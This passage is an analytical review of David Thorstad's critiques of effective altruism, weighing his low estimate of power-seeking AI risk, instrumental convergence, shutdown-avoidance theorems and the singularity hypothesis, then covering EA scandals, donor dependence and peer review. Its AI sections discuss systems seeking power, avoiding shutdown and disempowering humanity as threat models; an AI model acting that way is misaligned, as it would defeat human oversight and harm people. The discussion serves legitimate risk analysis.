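Carlsmith raised his overall risk estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Thorstad's estimate is about one in five million. Estimates from the other named reviewers who gave an overall figure ranged from 0.4% to more than 77%, so Thorstad is an outlier even among sceptics.

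Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive. Most of the gap comes from the third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, where his estimate is 400 times lower, and the fifth, on disempowerment, where it is 80 times lower. Together these make a factor of 32,000. His 0.5% for disempowerment is especially hard to defend, because it assumes that AI systems have already sought power and done about a trillion dollars of damage. If he had said 10% for the third premise and 5% for the fifth, his total would be about one in 4,500, which is a thousand times higher than his actual figure but still more than 200 times lower than Carlsmith's original 5%.

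Multiplying many premises may also push estimates down. Eli Lifland, a reviewer who put the risk at 30%, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. On this framing, safety also takes several steps, and failure at any one of them could be enough for catastrophe. Thorstad also cannot appeal to expert opinion on AI as he does on biology. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports a survey of 738 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

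### Would AI seek that much power?

Thorstad's low figure for the third premise reflects his doubts about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all pursue power because it helps with almost any goal. In his June 2026 paper, he grants that power is useful to nearly everyone. But he points out that money would help him too, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity.

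Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, since a system that slightly overvalues green tea is already misaligned. Researchers have documented worse cases, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a clearly immoral plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model will do during a long task, when nobody points out the moral problem and training has rewarded it for results.

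Other researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that can either shut down for good or enter a room with several further states. In most of the possible ways to distribute rewards among the states, the agent does better by entering the room, because the best state is more likely to be there. Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland, so either the danger has an easy fix or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

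His best objection is that training doesn't shuffle rewards at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but it isn't luck that someone wants to help her rather than harm her. This objection defeats the theorems as evidence about real systems. It doesn't show that training will produce good values, and we have to study the training to find out whether it will.

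### The singularity hypothesis

An older argument for AI risk relies on the singularity hypothesis, that self-improving AI will soon leave human intelligence far behind. In a model by Bostrom, the intelligence of AI doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt such growth:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth at this speed would be extraordinary.
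- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on it.
- One bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it can run at most ten times faster.
- Hardware runs into physical limits, such as overheating and the size of atoms.
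- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that we can't judge whether the pattern will last from one case in the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

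Bostrom models the speed of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by its difficulty. To get explosive growth, he assumes that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he assumes took roughly constant effort. But research effort grew eighteenfold over the period Thorstad cites, so improvement was getting harder.

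### The growth argument since 2024

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, asked whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone. The answer depends on whether research ability grows faster than research difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of software quality takes 1.8 times as much work as the one before, but also doubles how much work AI researchers can do. Each doubling then takes 0.9 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take about 6.5 years. If each doubling instead takes 2.2 times as much work as the one before, growth slows, and ten doublings take about 16 years.

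So ideas can get steadily harder to find while progress accelerates. Thorstad's blog series denies this, though the paper does not. The bottlenecks he describes still matter, because researchers need scarce computing power to test new software. Forethought later estimated that full automation of AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that weaker versions of the singularity hypothesis are a different claim and need a separate discussion. That is true, but a decade of progress in one year would be alarming even without infinite intelligence.

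His point about linear gains has also lost force. Chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and METR, an independent evaluator, published one in March 2025. It found that the length of tasks leading models could complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

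METR's trend counts against Thorstad's view that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains in ability. The trend doesn't show that AI was speeding up its own development, because people still did most of the research in those six years. His complaint against Chalmers also applies here, since we can't tell from a steep stretch of a curve how long it will stay steep.

Fast AI progress strengthens the case for existential risk in some respects. Thorstad had argued that slower growth would give people time to respond, let rival projects compete and leave some of the safety work to better-informed successors. Fast progress also supports longtermist claims about the value of the future. He thinks the most popular argument for a time of perils, that AI will guide humanity to lasting safety, also depends on a singularity.

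But his estimate of one in five million did not depend on slow progress. If we raise his figures for the first two premises, feasibility and incentives, to 100%, the total is still only about one in 700,000. The rest of the estimate depends on whether AI systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, and the length of task a model can complete doesn't measure either. Faster progress does leave less time to notice and correct a failure, and that alone should raise his 0.5% figure for disempowerment.

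## How effective altruist institutions behave and answer criticism

Thorstad also writes about who funds effective altruists' arguments and estimates, who checks them, and who feels welcome producing them. He started the blog a month after one of the movement's largest donors went bankrupt, and he drew much of his 2023 material from scandals.

### The Bostrom email and the TIME investigation

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, whose calculations of future lives Thorstad disputes, published an apology for a 1996 email to a mailing list. The email contained a racial slur and the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom called it disgusting and said he completely repudiated it, but he also said he would leave the question of genetic differences between groups to others, which many readers thought spoiled the apology. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the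 movement's main conferences and the EA Forum, condemned his words and said that all people count equally. His employer, Oxford, investigated, and Bostrom later published its conclusion that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

Thorstad wrote three posts about the episode in his series "Belonging", covering the email, the community's reaction and the prospects for reform. He asks in the series whose voices effective altruists hear, and who among them feels marginalised or mistreated. The Centre's statement could not settle these questions, because Forum users remained divided. Some argued that a taboo on discussing genetic differences between groups would itself do harm.

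The next month TIME published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 people. Seven women connected to the movement described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. A trustee of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that then housed the Centre, confirmed that one of the accounts was about him and resigned. The charity hired an outside law firm to examine his conduct and how the Centre's community health team, which handles such complaints, had responded.

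Thorstad discussed the TIME article in the fourth "Belonging" post and hoped he wouldn't have to write many more. He added none in 2024, which he called a calmer year. That is only weak evidence of reform, since journalists may just have found less to report.

### Speakers at Manifest

Thorstad's series "Human biodiversity" is named after a set of claims about genetic differences between races, which he calls the latest form of race science. He argues that both promoting and debating these claims do harm. One of his cases is Manifest, a yearly prediction market conference in Berkeley.

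In 2023 the organisers invited the political writer Richard Hanania. HuffPost had reported that August that he once wrote for white supremacist websites under a pseudonym. Hanania acknowledged the articles and disowned the views in them. Thorstad says that the organisers changed the invitation to a book signing after protests, that they made Hanania a special guest in 2024, and that he spoke in 2025. As examples of guests he objects to, Thorstad lists two from 2023, five from 2024, and three each from 2025 and 2026. The podcast Manifold recorded an episode at the 2026 conference with two of the guests he lists for that year.

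The organiser Austin Chen defended the 2024 guest list in *Why so many "racists" at Manifest*. He said he had invited about 40 of the 60 special guests himself, and asked critics to blame him rather than his colleagues or the venue. He said he had wanted speakers from many fields so that prediction markets would spread, and that he did not endorse everything they believed. The conference website featured 57 speakers, including the statistician Nate Silver and Joe Carlsmith. Thorstad's five examples equal less than a tenth of that number.

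But a few speakers can change who attends. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee faulted the Guardian's coverage of the conference but agreed with the central complaint about its speakers, saying they had attracted a significant number of people mainly interested in controversial topics, especially eugenics. Chen's defence also doesn't address the difference between selling someone a ticket and using their name to advertise the event.

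Manifest is weaker evidence about effective altruism than about neighbouring communities. The same attendee met few effective altruists there and found the atmosphere closer to that of the rationalists, an overlapping community centred on the website LessWrong. Thorstad accepts that human biodiversity plays a smaller role in many parts of effective altruism than among rationalists.

Forum readers criticised a later post in the series, about a popular blogger. In the discussion of *Human biodiversity*, some complained that Thorstad had quoted a humorous piece as if it were serious and had never tried to show that the blogger's claims were false. A reader who otherwise sided with him conceded that he could have flagged the humour. The complaint about quotation seems fair. The demand for a rebuttal partly misses his point that holding the debate is harmful, but readers who consider the question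 open are unlikely to accept that point without a rebuttal.

### Dependence on a few donors

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. The staff of his Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million in grants and investments that year, resigned as the company collapsed, and many grantees lost money they were counting on. The movement then relied even more on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away.

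In "Billionaire philanthropy", Thorstad writes about donors' motives, the sources of their wealth, their extravagant spending and how much influence they should have in a democracy. He told Into AI Safety that people who made their money in competitive markets are used to finding out when they are wrong. As philanthropists they no longer do, because everyone tells them what they want to hear. When a very large funder enters a small academic field such as AI ethics, researchers soon start agreeing with the funder, whatever the merits of the funder's views. He contrasts today's gratitude towards philanthropists with the suspicion that John D. Rockefeller met when Congress refused his foundation a federal charter. (Thorstad places this in the nineteenth century, but it happened shortly before the First World War.)

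Thorstad said on the podcast that worries about AI had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions", away from causes such as global health. The higher figure looks wrong, at least for 2024. The host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that about $180 million was spent on AI safety that year. About $136 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, which gave roughly twice as much to global health and wellbeing. Since one organisation provided three-quarters of the field's money, these numbers support Thorstad's complaint about dependence better than his claim about scale.

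Thorstad doesn't expect American legislators to close charities they consider inefficient, and isn't sure they should. He wants to persuade donors to spend less on existential risk and to recognise how much power their money gives them. He also suggests looking at where donations go. Buying malaria nets moves wealth from rich countries to poor ones, while paying a research lab in California concentrates it further. This is a reasonable test of where wealth ends up, but a lab developing a malaria vaccine could also fail it.

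Some changes have gone in the direction Thorstad wanted, though nothing suggests that he caused them. He had criticised the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor near Oxford that the charity Effective Ventures bought for about £15 million as a conference centre. The charity put it up for sale in 2024. It also began making its projects independent, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it wanted to work with more donors. That should reduce each donor's power, but it won't satisfy critics who object to wealthy people having this much influence at all.

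### Who checks the work

Thorstad's case for outside criticism draws on a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, which he describes in *Getting it right*. They think that people reason largely to defend what they or their group already believe, so people are bad at finding their own mistakes but can often recognise a good argument when someone else makes it. Open disagreement can therefore lead a group to the truth, whereas a group of like-minded people becomes more confident and more extreme. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that this is harder to avoid for people who read the same media, write on the same forums and live in the same houses.

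He therefore objects to the movement's reliance on forum posts and reports that no journal has reviewed. He was disheartened by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligent AI, because he thought its writers could have done better research and had packaged what they did for quick attention. He wants researchers to submit their work to journals, or at least write proper papers. Review also has to have consequences. Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of some of its reports, but Thorstad says it did not always act on unenthusiastic reviews.

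Chen, who approved the blog's Manifund grant, wrote on the application that he agreed with much of Thorstad's discussion of peer review, though he disagreed with him about Wytham Abbey. But journals are slow, and Thorstad's own paper on the singularity hypothesis took about four years to appear. Journals may also be unwilling to publish on the subject at all. The editor who turned down Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems would probably not have welcomed a paper defending them either. Carlsmith's report suggests a practical alternative. Outside reviewers published their own estimates, so readers could see where they disagreed.

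"Epistemics" also discusses how far members should defer to authority within the movement. A blogger who works at the research organisation Forethought defends the movement's leaders in *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*. He used to wonder whether anyone had done enough research before ranking engineered pandemics above nuclear weapons as an existential risk, but he became steadily more impressed as he got to know the people who shape such beliefs. His change of mind is some evidence in their favour, but outsiders cannot check his impression. Someone who accepts the ranking because the leaders are impressive is deferring in the way that worries Thorstad.

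The fifth "Epistemics" post, from July 2023, is about cost-effectiveness analysis. Some effective altruists used to dismiss political action because nobody had calculated its benefits per dollar. Thorstad asked why some of the same people now support longtermist projects without such calculations. If they had found new arguments, he wanted to hear them. Otherwise, he wrote, critics might suspect that the explanation was "sociological rather than philosophical".

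The Forum user smountjoy, in *The value of cost-effectiveness analysis*, admitted to making this switch. After reconsidering the arguments, smountjoy thought it was justified, but agreed that the whole situation looked like motivated reasoning. According to smountjoy, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky had given a more innocent explanation, saying that he began with a narrow focus because that was practical and widened it as he learned more.

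Another reader thought that large errors matter less when a mistaken project does no harm. For example, a pandemic programme that misjudged the threat might still get rid of seasonal flu. A third reader replied that AI safety research can speed up the development of dangerous systems, and that drawing attention to biological risks can spread dangerous information. A project that might backfire needs more than a large possible benefit to justify it, which is a good reason to make even rough calculations.

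### Whether institutions answered his arguments

Effective altruists have given Thorstad far more support than critics usually get. The Global Priorities Institute employed him while he argued against the theory it was best known for, and it circulated his papers. He has spoken at the movement's conferences, consulted for Open Philanthropy and won prizes for Forum posts. By March 2026 he had counted at least 115 Forum posts discussing his work. In *Getting it right* he also praises a $120,000 contest for criticism on the Forum in 2022 and a $225,000 contest in 2023 for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, which Open Philanthropy ran itself. He says he does not do half as much to promote criticism of his own views.

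Paying for criticism does not ensure that it addresses the worst problems. One Forum user counted only four essays that criticised effective altruism itself among the 31 winners in 2022. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* later complained that the judges had overlooked an essay about conflicts of interest shortly before FTX collapsed. Anyone could already see how much the movement depended on a few donors, though an essay contest could not be expected to uncover a fraud.

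In May 2025 a Forum user asked whether any leading organisation or longtermist had responded officially, or nearly officially, to Thorstad's work on the mathematics of existential risk. 80,000 Hours had by then concentrated on AI, and the user believed this was partly for longtermist reasons. Nobody could point to an official reply, but commenters offered Shulman's remarks, models of future risk by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and a paper by Tarsney that predated the blog posts. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may depend on debatable empirical claims or on a willingness to gamble on tiny probabilities, and Thorstad could accept most of this conclusion.

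Philip Trammell, who knows Thorstad well, said as far as he could see, every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". People who knew the earlier literature found nothing new and moved on, while newcomers assumed nobody had an answer. By the time a reply seemed worthwhile, most of the small group able to write one had left for other projects. He thought they left mainly because AI was advancing faster than they had expected, which made philosophical work on AI seem more valuable.

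Another commenter thought longtermism had simply lost momentum, first because intellectuals received it with hostility in 2022 and then because FTX collapsed. The top eight posts under the Forum's longtermism tag were all about three years old. Trammell replied that FTX had mattered only slightly. The posts' ages can't show how much FTX mattered, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX went bankrupt, and either event could have drawn people away.

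Trammell's account of where the philosophers went is plausible, but his claim that the arguments were already refuted is much too broad. His main example, donations to asteroid monitoring, concerns the paper on scope and does not defend the published estimates whose arithmetic Thorstad corrected. Trammell also said that he had emailed Thorstad an objection to the time of perils paper the previous November and written again in February, and heard only that Thorstad was too busy to consider it.

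The fullest replies since then have come from individuals such as Chappell. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published a formal answer to the papers on the value of reducing risk. The response on AI growth has been better. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that the research group Epoch AI and some people at Open Philanthropy had tried to build models that challenge his view of the singularity.

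The organisations might not need longtermism to justify their work on AI. If AI could kill people alive today, saving them might be reason enough, as the user who started the discussion conceded. But an organisation that relies on that argument could publish the calculation. One that relies on the far future could state, as another commenter asked, how long it expects the time of perils to last and how much its work reduces the risk, with evidence for both.
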